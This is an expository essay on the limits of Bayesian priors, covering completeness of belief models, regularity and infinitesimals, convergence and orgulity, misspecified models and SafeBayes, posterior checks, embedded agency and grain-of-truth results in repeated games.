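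The difference comes from what happens after infinitely many levels. Suppose there is an infinite list of conditions that Bob's knowledge might meet, and for every n, Ann considers it possible that he meets the first n. This doesn't settle whether she considers it possible that he meets them all, so her hierarchy needs a further level to specify that. With probabilities, the earlier levels would already determine the answer. If she gives a probability of 0.3 + 0.7/2^n to his meeting the first n conditions, then by the usual rules she must give 0.3 to his meeting all of them. With knowledge, the further level leaves new questions open for the level after it. Heifetz and Samet proved that this never stops, even if we number the levels with ordinals. For any knowledge space, another one makes distinctions at some still higher level, so none contains all the others.

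Even a model of ordinary belief can fail to be complete if the players can believe too many things. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler gave the following example in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006):

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Bob's *assumption* is his strongest belief, which implies everything else he believes. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe that his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is true. She knows her own beliefs, so she believes that his assumption is right, and therefore doesn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is false. She knows this too, so she believes that his assumption is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no state of any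 model can contain this combination of beliefs.

Brandenburger and Keisler prove that every model has such a hole if the players can use the same logical language as the person who builds the model. There is always some statement that the players can think about but can't assume. Complete models exist for weaker languages, including one without negation, in which the players can't express that an assumption is wrong. A universal type space is complete in the different sense that it has a type for every probability distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that Bob can assume every set of states that someone can describe.

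Mertens and Zamir's construction also takes S as given. If the only states in S are rain and no rain, T includes every coherent hierarchy of beliefs about the weather, but none of Ann's types contains a belief about whether the forecaster is sincere.

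## Can one prior give every possible world a chance?

An agent that groups worlds by the observations they would produce still needs a prior over the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. No prior can give every sequence a positive probability. Ideally one would, because a sequence that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

Every prior gives probability zero to almost all possible worlds. At most n worlds can have a probability of 1/n or more, because the probabilities of n + 1 such worlds would add up to more than one. For example, at most two worlds can have a probability of 1/2 or more. Every world with a positive probability meets one of these thresholds, so we can list all such worlds by starting with those at 1/2 or more, then adding those at 1/3 or more, and so on. But the diagonal argument shows that no list contains all the infinite sequences, and those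 left out have probability zero. The universal prior, for example, gives positive probability to each computable sequence and zero to every other individual sequence.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

A prior is *regular* if it gives probability zero only to what is impossible. One argument for regularity concerns a ticket that pays a million pounds if a fair coin lands heads forever. An agent that gives that outcome probability zero has no reason to keep the ticket, even though keeping it is free and it could pay out.

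The counting argument relies on probabilities being ordinary numbers. An *infinitesimal* is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n, so any number of worlds can have infinitesimal probabilities that are all below every threshold in the argument. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) defends a theory with such probabilities, which are regular and still add up over infinite collections.

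Timothy Williamson's *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?* (2007) argues that some possible outcomes must have probability zero. In his example, a fair coin is tossed once a second forever. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss from the second onward does. The first toss is independent of the others, so p = q/2. But the tosses from the second onward are also an endless series of fair tosses, starting one second later, so p = q. Both equations can hold only if p = 0. Infinitesimals obey the same algebra, so allowing infinitesimal probabilities doesn't change the result.

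A defender of regularity can reply that the two events differ. Only one sequence has heads on every toss, but two have heads from the second toss onward, because the first toss can land either way. Williamson responds by adding a second fair coin, first tossed at the same moment as the first coin's second toss. From then on, the two coins are tossed in the same way at the same times, so heads forever should be equally probable for both. Heads forever should also be as probable for the second coin as it was for the first coin before its first toss. To keep regularity, the defender has to deny one of these claims.

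Ruth Weintraub argued in 2008 that the shorter series is part of the longer one, and that this could explain the difference in probability. In *More trouble for regular probabilitites*, Parker (2013) constructs cases where her reply doesn't apply, because the sets he compares are bounded and don't overlap. He concludes that regular chances can't follow from physical laws that are the same at every place and time. A defender of regularity can accept this, but must then explain why moving an experiment changes the chances of its outcomes.

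Infinitesimals also do little to help the agent learn. If every sequence starts with the same infinitesimal probability ε, then after the agent sees n ones, the probability of "all ones" is 2ⁿε. This is still infinitesimal for every finite n, so the agent never finds "all ones" plausible.

### Learning from a zero

An agent can sometimes learn a truth to which it gave probability zero. For example, an agent that doesn't know a coin's bias might spread its prior evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. This prior gives probability zero to a bias of exactly 1/3, but a positive probability to every range around 1/3. If the true bias is 1/3, the agent's probability will almost certainly concentrate in ever narrower ranges around that value as it sees more flips.

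*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) recounts results by the statistician David Freedman on when Bayesian agents converge on the truth. If a chance process has finitely many possible outcomes, it is enough for the agent's prior to give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. With infinitely many outcomes, an agent can satisfy this condition and still become ever more certain of a false hypothesis.

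For sequences, the matching condition is that every finite beginning gets a positive probability. The fair-coin prior meets it in the most even-handed way, by giving each beginning of n digits a probability of 1/2ⁿ. After 20 ones, the probability that the next digit is 1 is

(1/2²¹) / (1/2²⁰) = 1/2.

The agent has correctly discarded all the sequences that don't begin with 20 ones. But half the remaining probability belongs to sequences that continue with a 1 and half to sequences that continue with a 0, so the agent still gives a 1 and a 0 equal chances of coming next, as it did at the start.

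We can change this by having the agent give probability 1/1000 to "all ones" and the rest to the fair coin. Each 1 the agent sees then doubles the odds on "all ones". The table compares this agent with the two others.

| Ones seen | Probability of "all ones", starting at 1/1000 | Next digit is 1, same agent | Next digit is 1, fair-coin prior | Next digit is 1, even prior over biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
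| 0 | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.516 | 0.5 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.506 | 0.753 | 0.5 | 0.917 |
| 15 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.5 | 0.941 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.5 | 0.955 |

Another agent might give the 1/1000 to "twenty ones, then zeros forever". After 20 ones, it assigns probability 0.9995 to a 0 coming next. Both agents conditionalize on the same observations, so their opposite predictions come entirely from the sequences they favoured in advance.

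A similar point applies to learning methods in general, as the *no-free-lunch theorems* in machine learning show. A simple version counts all sequences of 0s and 1s of a given length equally. Half of those that share a given beginning continue with a 1, so every method of guessing the next digit is right half the time on average. Sterkenburg draws the usual lesson that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and harm it in others. He adds that the exact result depends on what counts as success, and that some weak enough standards allow a method to succeed everywhere.

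The theorem's average counts every sequence equally, which amounts to adopting the fair-coin prior. Someone with good reason to expect regularities can reject that average, so the theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good in the actual world. But the agent needs to expect regularities from the start, because no amount of evidence will lead it to expect them if it starts with the fair-coin prior.

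### A sequence that defeats the predictor

The counting argument shows that every prior neglects some sequences, but it doesn't identify them. A diagonal argument constructs one for any predictor, meaning any rule that gives a probability for the next digit after each finite beginning. For the first digit, we choose one to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. There is always at least one, because the two probabilities add up to one. We choose each later digit the same way, given the digits before it. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit of the resulting sequence.

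For example, after seeing n digits, k of them ones, the agent with the even prior over biases assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next digit being 1. This starts at 1/2, so we may choose a 1. The probability of another 1 is then 2/3, so we choose the less likely digit, 0. That returns the probability to 1/2, and we choose a 1 again. The result is 101010…, a pattern most people would recognise within a few digits. The agent has considered every possible bias, but under all of its hypotheses each digit is independent of the one before.

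Giving 101010… some weight of its own produces a different predictor, and the same procedure then constructs a different sequence to defeat it.

It follows that no prior dominates every hypothesis. To dominate the hypothesis that the sequence is certain to occur, the predictor's prior would have to give the first n digits at least some fixed positive probability w, for every n. But it gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2 given the digits before it, so it gives the first n digits at most 1/2ⁿ, which eventually falls below any such w. If w were 1/1000, for example, ten digits would be enough, since 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1024.

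The argument shows that no predictor can be guaranteed to do well on every sequence. A predictor may still do well in the actual world, because each sequence in the argument is tailored to one predictor, and we have no general reason to expect nature to produce it.

### Putnam and the universal method

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal logic of inductive reasoning. Putnam set two conditions for an adequate method. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both. If a program computes the predictions, another program can consult it and print the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence is a computable pattern that the method never detects. (If the first program can only approximate its probabilities, the second picks a digit with a probability below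 0.51, and the argument still works.)

A mixture that gives positive weight to every computable sequence detects all these patterns because of the loss bound, so it can't be computable. Sterkenburg examines how this affects two reasons for calling such a mixture universal.

The first is that it succeeds wherever the observations come from a computable process. This assumes that nature is computable, which is hard to establish. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

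The second reason avoids assumptions about nature. People can use only computable methods, so a predictor might count as universal if it does about as well as any computable method, whatever happens. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction similarly. He accepted that it might fail, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. By the loss bound, the mixture of all computable predictors comes close to matching every computable method, even on uncomputable sequences. But the mixture isn't itself computable, so people can't use it.

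Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, tries to avoid this problem by using semimeasures, whose mixture belongs to its own class. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that a second diagonal argument defeats this approach. Suppose we could approximate the agent's predictions from below, as we can its prior. We would show the agent ones until our estimate of the probability of another 1 rose above 1/2, which must happen eventually because the agent learns every computable sequence, including 111…. We would then show it a 0, and repeat this procedure forever. The result would be a computable sequence on which the agent infinitely often gives the next bit a probability below 1/2, although it is supposed to learn every such sequence. So we can't approximate its predictions from below.

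A program can still produce estimates that converge to each prediction. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI's choices of action are harder to compute, and that no program's estimates are guaranteed to converge to them. A program can, however, produce estimates that converge to the choices of a nearly optimal version.

Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to stop the program at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the predictions are computable, and Putnam's original argument applies to them. If no computable rule does, no one can carry out the method. Sterkenburg also considers admitting every predictor whose estimates converge, but the diagonal argument also applies at that level and every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputability. He concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

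### Certain of success

Despite these limits, the usual rules of probability make a Bayesian agent certain that its credence in any hypothesis about the sequence will converge to the truth as the digits come in, in the sense that its own prior gives failure a probability of zero. Belot thinks this makes arrogance a requirement of rationality.

In Belot's example, an agent sees a sequence digit by digit and has to judge whether the sequence has some property that no finite beginning can settle, such as ending in zeros forever. The agent fails if its credence in the property doesn't eventually stay on the correct side of 1/2. Belot calls a prior *open-minded* if, whatever the agent has seen, some further digits would bring this credence to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2.

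One such prior gives half its probability to the fair coin and half to sequences that end in zeros forever. Within the second half, 1/2 goes to the all-zeros sequence and 1/4ᵏ goes to each sequence whose last 1 is in place k. If the latest 1 the agent has seen is in place k, its credence in "zeros forever" reaches 1/2 only once k zeros have followed that 1. A 1 in first place followed by one zero therefore brings this credence above 1/2. A 1 in third place brings it down, three zeros bring it back up, and a 1 in seventh place brings it down again. If the ones continue in places 15, 31, 63 and so on, with zeros in between, the agent keeps changing its mind forever.

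The agent gives this kind of failure a probability of zero. If the digits come from a fair coin, the expected number of false alarms after a 1 is only one half over all time, because the agent needs longer and longer runs of zeros to trigger one. But Belot measures how common failure is by a topological standard, which we can state as a game. Two players take turns extending a sequence, each adding a finite block of digits. A property is *typical* if the second player can ensure that the finished sequence has it, whatever the first player does. Here the second player adds zeros until the agent's credence reaches 1/2, and then adds a 1. This makes the agent change its mind on every turn, so failure is typical. The same strategy works against any open-minded prior.

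Belot accepts that any open-minded method, Bayesian or not, will fail on typical sequences. He objects that a Bayesian can't admit to any chance of failing. He also considers whether rationality might forbid open-minded priors, but finds this strange. Someone watching a physical system that may be chaotic can reasonably think that no finite record would permanently settle whether its behaviour is periodic. A closed-minded prior wouldn't remove the problem anyway. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* shows that forecasters are certain their probabilities will match the observed frequencies, although on typical sequences they don't match.

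Kadane, Schervish and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that the topological standard itself demands extreme opinions. On each turn of the game, the second player can add enough ones to bring their share above 99 per cent, and then enough zeros to bring it below 1 per cent, so in a typical sequence the share of ones never settles down. Someone who gave typical properties a probability of one would have to be certain that the share of heads in repeated coin tosses swings back and forth forever. This is a good reason not to use typicality as a guide to belief, but it doesn't refute Belot's weaker claim that an agent may give some probability to a typical outcome, which is all he needs.

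The problem also depends on the question. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of questions for which success is typical, but finds that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it isn't.

Elga's *Bayesian humility* (2016) would let the agent doubt itself by giving up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of incompatible events occurs must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. In the example, a false alarm at any particular late place is very improbable, and under the usual rules the total for all places after the hundredth is tiny too. Without countable additivity, the agent can keep all the small probabilities and still give 0.1 to being fooled forever. Nielsen and Stewart's *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* develops this approach. Huttegger's *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022)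 notes that agents who use sets of probability distributions can also avoid the charge.

The drawback of giving up countable additivity is that accounts of learning in infinite collections generally rely on it. Some priors that violate it give a positive probability to the evidence making the agent ever more confident of something false. An agent with such a prior can admit that it may be fooled, but the theorem that gave it a reason to expect more evidence to help no longer applies.

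## What happens when the actual world is left out of the prior?

A Bayesian agent is certain in advance that more evidence will lead it to the truth, but it counts only the possibilities in its prior. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a condition that justifies this confidence in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Let μ be the true distribution over sequences of observations and P the agent's prior. Suppose that every event with a positive probability under μ also has a positive probability under P. Then, with probability one under μ, the largest gap

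|P(A | x₁…xₙ) − μ(A | x₁…xₙ)|

over all events A shrinks to zero as n grows. The events include claims about the whole infinite future, so the agent and someone who knew the truth would end up agreeing about everything still to come.

A grain of truth is enough to meet the condition. Suppose the observations are all ones. The agent that gave "all ones" a weight of 1/1000, and the rest to the fair coin, is 99.9 per cent sure after 20 ones that the next million digits will be ones too. The agent with the even prior over biases gave "all ones" probability zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it. After 20 ones it strongly expects another, but it gives a million more ones a probability of only 0.00002. Its predictions for the next digit converge to the truth, but however many ones it sees, it still gives probability zero to all future digits being ones.

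*Merging* also concerns only what the agent will actually observe. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a forum essay, points out that an agent can still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently, like the agent that never pulled lever B.

The essay calls it extremely unrealistic to assume that the prior gives the truth positive weight, because the real world is too complex for any agent's hypotheses. A commenter objects that an agent can sometimes identify a process it couldn't simulate. Suppose a machine examines networks of people and reports either the size of the largest group who all know one another, or the size of the largest group who are all strangers. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But an agent with just these two hypotheses can tell which is true by showing the machine a network of 100 people who all know one another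 and seeing whether it reports 100 or 1. A reply accepts the example but calls such cases contrived. It says it is implausible that anyone could write down a hypothesis class that an agent can feasibly learn from and that contains an exact description of the universe.

### The nearest hypothesis

A prior that gives the true hypothesis no weight is *misspecified*. The agent can still conditionalize, and we can often work out where its probabilities will go. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the agent's prior allows only a bias of 3/4 or 1/4 and gives each a weight of 1/2. The *relative entropy* between a true bias p and a hypothesis q is

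D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the extra log loss per toss, on average, from predicting with q instead of p. Here it is 0.08 bits for the hypothesis 3/4 and 0.40 bits for the hypothesis 1/4, so 3/4 is nearer to the truth. After 100 tosses, heads will typically lead by about 20, and the odds on 3/4 will be about 3.5 billion to one.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates in this way on the hypotheses nearest to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much larger hypothesis classes. Their conditions limit the size of the class and require enough prior weight near these nearest hypotheses.

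Berk's theorem allows several hypotheses to be equally near, and he gives an example in which the posterior then never settles down. The two-bias agent behaves like this if the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on 3/4 by (3/4)/(1/4) = 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds are

3^(heads − tails).

When heads lead by 6, the odds are 729 to 1, and the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. It is equally sure that the coin favours tails when tails lead by 6. With a fair coin, each side will lead by 6 infinitely often, so the agent switches forever between two false beliefs, nearly certain of each in turn. It spends little time in between, since after 10,000 tosses there is a 96 per cent chance that one side leads by at least 6.

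Adding the missing biases between 1/4 and 3/4 would cure this agent, but a continuous range of biases isn't always enough. The agent with the even prior makes its predictions by *Laplace's rule of succession*, (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips, which acts as if it had already seen one extra head and one extra tail. On alternating flips the rule misses the pattern, but its predictions converge to 1/2, the best anyone can do with a fixed bias. The forum essay contrasts this with a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last:

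| Flips so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads by Laplace's rule | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

At the end of each block, the agent favours the side that came up in it. It keeps favouring that side, now the wrong one, for about a third of the next block, which is 11 flips in the block of 32, 21 in the block of 64 and 43 in the block of 128. The agent never settles on one side, because the share of heads keeps moving between one third and two thirds, but its confidence at the end of each block keeps growing. After 255 flips, just before a run of 256 heads, it gives a bias toward heads a probability of less than one in ten million.

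### What the loss bound still guarantees

The proof of the loss bound compares the mixture with the true hypothesis, but doesn't depend on that hypothesis being true. So on any sequence, the agent's total log loss is at most log(1/w) above that of any hypothesis of weight w in its class, even if all its hypotheses are false. The two-bias agent's total loss is always at most one bit above that of the better of its two hypotheses. But on a fair coin, each hypothesis loses an average of 1.21 bits per toss, while predicting 1/2 every time loses only 1 bit per toss.

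*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists problems an agent can have when its prior lacks a grain of truth. Its posterior can oscillate forever, as we have seen. Its probabilities may not be *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a probability of 75 per cent may not happen 75 per cent of the time. The two-bias agent, for example, spends long periods giving heads a probability of about 75 per cent, although the coin lands heads half the time. The agent's estimates of averages can also be arbitrarily bad, and it may draw false conclusions about *latent variables*, which are quantities it can't observe directly.

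The insincere forecaster illustrates the problem with latent variables. Suppose the agent's prior allows only sincere forecasters, whose abilities range from random guessing to always being right. The insincere forecaster is wrong most of the time, so the nearest hypothesis is that he guesses at random. The agent will therefore conclude that the forecaster knows nothing about the weather, although he is well informed.

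Demski and Garrabrant also list causal structure among the things the agent may get wrong. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both. If the agent's hypotheses allow barometers to cause storms but leave out air pressure, it may predict storms very well but try to prevent one by holding the barometer's needle in place.

The bound doesn't guarantee good choices either. Suppose it rains on half of all days, independently, and an agent without a forecast considers only two possible chances of rain, 3/4 and 1/4. When it is almost sure the chance is 1/4, it leaves the umbrella at home. It expects an average utility of 7.5 but gets 5, while carrying the umbrella would have given it 7. This happens even though its log loss always stays within one bit of its better hypothesis's log loss.

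### Ryabko's mixtures

Even the guarantee about log loss requires every hypothesis to have positive weight, which is impossible for an uncountable class such as the set of all biases. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) shows that, for any class and any predictor, Bayesian or not, some mixture of countably many hypotheses from the class has a long-run average log loss at least as good as that predictor's, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) adds that some Bayesian predictor also does nearly as well at every finite time, with a total loss after n observations that exceeds the other predictor's by at most an amount of order log n.

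If the truth can lie outside the class of hypotheses, we can only ask the agent to predict about as well as the best hypothesis in the class. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, constructs a class for which some predictor achieves this on any data, but no Bayesian mixture of the hypotheses does.

The construction starts from sequences of 0s and 1s in which a third of the digits are ones. Each such sequence x has its own hypothesis, which assigns probability 1/3 to a 1 and 2/3 to a 0 as long as the observations follow x. After the first departure from x, it assigns probability 1 to every further symbol being a 2. If the observations are one of these sequences, the hypothesis built for that sequence has a log loss of about 0.92 bits per digit, or 92 bits over 100 digits. A predictor that treats every digit as a toss of a coin that lands on 1 with probability 1/3 has the same loss, without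 being built for a particular sequence.

A Bayesian mixture has to divide its weight among the hypotheses. The first 100 digits can form about 2^92 typical sequences, and only the hypotheses built for sequences with the right beginning are useful. On a typical sequence, those hypotheses share a weight of about 2^−92. The mixture therefore loses 92 bits because the useful hypotheses have so little weight, and another 92 because even the right hypothesis treats the digits as random. Its total loss is 184 bits, more than the roughly 158 bits lost by guessing evenly among the three symbols.

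The problem is the class, and Ryabko argues that other general methods of combining predictions would fail here too. A mixture of the sequences themselves, each treated as a deterministic world, would lose only about 92 bits. Ryabko therefore recommends choosing a class large enough to include the truth, even if much of what it contains is unpredictable. For example, a forecaster who understands the weather between sudden changes, but not when the changes occur, should allow them to occur at any time rather than leave them out and rely on a mixture of false hypotheses.

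No countable class can cause this trouble, because each hypothesis can have a fixed positive weight w, and the extra loss never exceeds log(1/w). The universal prior therefore avoids it. But a finite class of 2^92 equally weighted hypotheses allows an extra loss of 92 bits, so over 100 digits an agent could hardly tell such a class from one that does cause the trouble.

### Too many wrong models

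Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that a misspecified prior can cause problems in linear regression, one of the most common tasks in statistics. In linear regression, a statistician predicts a quantity y by modeling it as a weighted sum of other measurements plus random noise. She may not know how many measurements matter, so she can give some prior weight to each of several models, which use none of the measurements, the first one, the first two, and so on.

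Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) describe the experiments most fully in the longer first version of the paper. They generated artificial data with 50 or 100 measurements per case, of which only the first four affected y, each with a weight of 0.1. In the control experiment, the noise had a variance of 1/40 in every case. In the other experiment, they tossed a fair coin for each case. If it landed heads, y and all the measurements were exactly zero, and if it landed tails, the noise had a variance of 1/20. The average variance was still 1/40, and the model with the first four measurements still gave the best predictions. The only error in the prior was that every model assumed equal noise in all cases.

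In the control experiment, the Bayesian method predicted y very well and found the right number of measurements. In the other experiment, with 50 measurements, it did much worse. Up to a sample size of 100, its squared prediction error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times the lowest possible. It favoured models with far too many measurements and overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 measurements than with 50. The zero cases ought to have been harmless, because they lie exactly on the line the method was meant to find.

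The two-bias coin suggests part of the explanation. If the true bias is 0.6, there is a 6 per cent chance that tails lead after 50 tosses, in which case the agent favours the worse of its two hypotheses. If the true bias were 3/4, that chance would be 0.004 per cent. So a misspecified prior makes it easier for a bad hypothesis to get ahead by luck, and a large class contains many bad hypotheses that could do so.

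Grünwald and van Ommen explain this more fully through what they call *hypercompression*, which occurs because a mixture can predict better than any of the hypotheses in it. When the two-bias agent finds its hypotheses equally probable, it gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is correct for a fair coin even though both hypotheses are wrong. In the regression experiments, the posterior combined many poor models into a mixture with a low log loss, as the bound requires. But a low log loss implies a low squared error only for the individual models, and the mixture resembled none of them.

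Their repair is to make the agent learn more slowly. Each hypothesis gives the data a probability, which they raise to a power η, called the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary conditionalization, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing. With η = 0.1, a lead of 10 heads would give the two-bias agent odds of 3 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1, though a large enough lead would still make it nearly certain.

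Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order and calculates the average loss from predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then picks the value with the lowest total. Poor hypotheses that predict well only as a mixture score badly on this test. SafeBayes did nearly as well as the ordinary method in the control experiment and far better in the other. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing η failed because they favor the low log loss that causes the problem.

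Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to cause problems. Because they used finitely many models, they could suggest but not prove that the method would never recover with infinitely many. The effect was smaller but persisted when the zero cases had a little noise of their own. They also cite later work in which SafeBayes did substantially better on several real data sets, but acknowledge in the supplementary material that it can't handle every kind of misspecification.

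An agent with a learning rate below 1 violates conditionalization, but it can benefit from doing so when its prior leaves out the actual world.

Bayesian estimates can also fail when the class contains the truth. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, considered a statistician who measures a quantity repeatedly without knowing how the errors are distributed. She uses a standard prior that spreads its weight very widely over possible error distributions. For some of these distributions, her estimate never converges to the true quantity. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the cause differs from that of the failure they study. Here the truth is in the class, but the prior gives too little weight to the distributions near it.

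### Checking the prior from outside

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that good Bayesian statisticians find such errors by simulating data from a fitted model and comparing it with the real data, rather than relying on conditionalization. If the two differ in an important way, they revise the model. In Gelman and Shalizi's view, scientists test any theory this way, and they can do so without having an alternative on the list.

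For the sequence of doubling blocks, a check makes it obvious that the agent's model is wrong. After 255 flips, the agent that uses Laplace's rule believes the coin has a heads bias of about 1/3. Sequences simulated with this bias switch between heads and tails about 113 times, but the actual sequence has switched only 7 times. Conditionalization can't reveal the error, because all the agent's hypotheses treat the order of the flips as irrelevant.

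John Kruschke replied in *Posterior Predictive Checks Can and Should Be Bayesian* (2013). He agrees that checks are important for getting beyond the original list of models, but he thinks a statistician should then add an alternative and compare it with the old model in the Bayesian way. We count switches because we suspect that each flip tends to repeat the previous one. If we make that a hypothesis, with a uniform prior over the probability of a repeat, its total log loss on the 255 flips is about 53 bits, compared with 238 for Laplace's rule. An agent that had given this hypothesis a prior weight of only one in a billion would be practically certain of it after these flips.

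Kruschke's comparison is more informative than a bare rejection, but it needs an alternative that gives the data a definite probability. The hypothesis that "something else is going on" doesn't give one, so an agent can't put it in the prior and wait for evidence to support it. Gelman and Shalizi's check is useful before anyone has thought of the right alternative, though an agent with a complete prior would never need it.

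### An infinite or uncomputable universe

Bostrom warns in a later chapter of *Superintelligence* that designers could build this kind of omission into a powerful AI. If the AI's prior gives probability zero to an infinite universe, no astronomical evidence will persuade it that the universe is infinite, and it may make foolish choices as a result. He adds that many of the priors researchers discuss, including those based on Kolmogorov complexity, rule out any universe that a computer couldn't simulate. An AI could be wrong about one fundamental question like this and still be competent enough at everything else to become very powerful.

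Demski and Garrabrant defend AIXI with the loss bound, which requires AIXI's rivals to be computable but doesn't require the world to be. Their defence covers AIXI's predictions, and they note that the existing optimality results for its actions do assume that its hypothesis class contains the true world. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme the forum essay introduces, is harsher, describing Bayesian agents as having "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

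Good predictions may not be enough for good decisions. If the universe is infinite, an agent might wrongly believe that it is finite but too large for any telescope to ever tell the difference. The agent will then predict every observation correctly, but it may still misjudge how many people its actions affect.

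## What if the agent is part of the world it reasons about?

A designer could address Bostrom's warning by giving an infinite universe some weight in the AI's prior. But the AI would also be a physical part of that universe, so a complete prior would have to cover worlds that contain the AI itself, including its memory and calculations. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent *embedded*, and use two characters to explain what changes. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as the rest of it. Bostrom's agent and AIXI are like Alexei, while people and computers are like Emmy.

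### Smaller than the world

Emmy's brain is a small part of her world, so it cannot hold a model that records every other part separately. The model would also have to include Emmy, and a full model of her would take up her whole mind. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she may be unable to store even one complete hypothesis, whereas a Bayesian agent starts with all of them.

More memory wouldn't always help, because Emmy's model can affect what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map a road before it is finished. The builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so any map the person draws will be wrong.

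AIXI is not computable, so it is not among its own hypotheses, which are all computable. Computable versions of AIXI have a similar problem. Suppose an agent considers every program of up to 20 bits and runs each for a thousand steps. There are about two million such programs, so the agent needs about two billion steps, but none of its hypotheses runs for more than a thousand. If two of these agents meet, neither is included in the other's prior, because each runs for too many steps.

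One objection is that an agent can learn about something without being able to simulate it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can work out from them whether White can always win. Demski and Garrabrant accept that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe might similarly fit in Emmy's memory. She would then have the right hypothesis but could deduce only a few of its consequences. To conditionalize, however, she needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to what she observes, and if she can't calculate it, she doesn't know how much to change the hypothesis's probability.

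An agent smaller than the world can sometimes identify the truth from a few easy tests, as with the machine that examined networks of people, though Kosoy considers such cases contrived. But the agent needs tests whose results it can predict, and we have no guarantee that the universe as a whole provides them.

### Players who learn about each other

The problem is most severe when the world contains a second agent as capable as the first. Game theorists encountered it when they asked how players reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a Bayesian answer in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players repeat one game forever, know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and maximises expected utility. If every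 player's prior contains a grain of truth, their predictions converge to the truth, and their play eventually becomes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in which the condition holds. Ann and Bob repeatedly play the *prisoner's dilemma*, where each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each thinks the other will cooperate until betrayed or until some fixed round, which may never come, and then defect forever. For example, mutual cooperation might earn each player 3 points and mutual defection 1 point, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If Ann is sure that Bob plans to defect from round 10, starting to defect in round 8, 9 or 10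 gives her a total of 6, 8 or 7 points respectively over those three rounds. She should therefore start in round 9, which is one of the strategies Bob considers possible. The same is true of her best strategy when she is unsure of Bob's plans, so each player's prior contains the other's actual strategy. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if the players also consider *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If Ann has just defected because she feared a betrayal, she may now want to cooperate again in case Bob is forgiving, but no strategy on the extended list does this.

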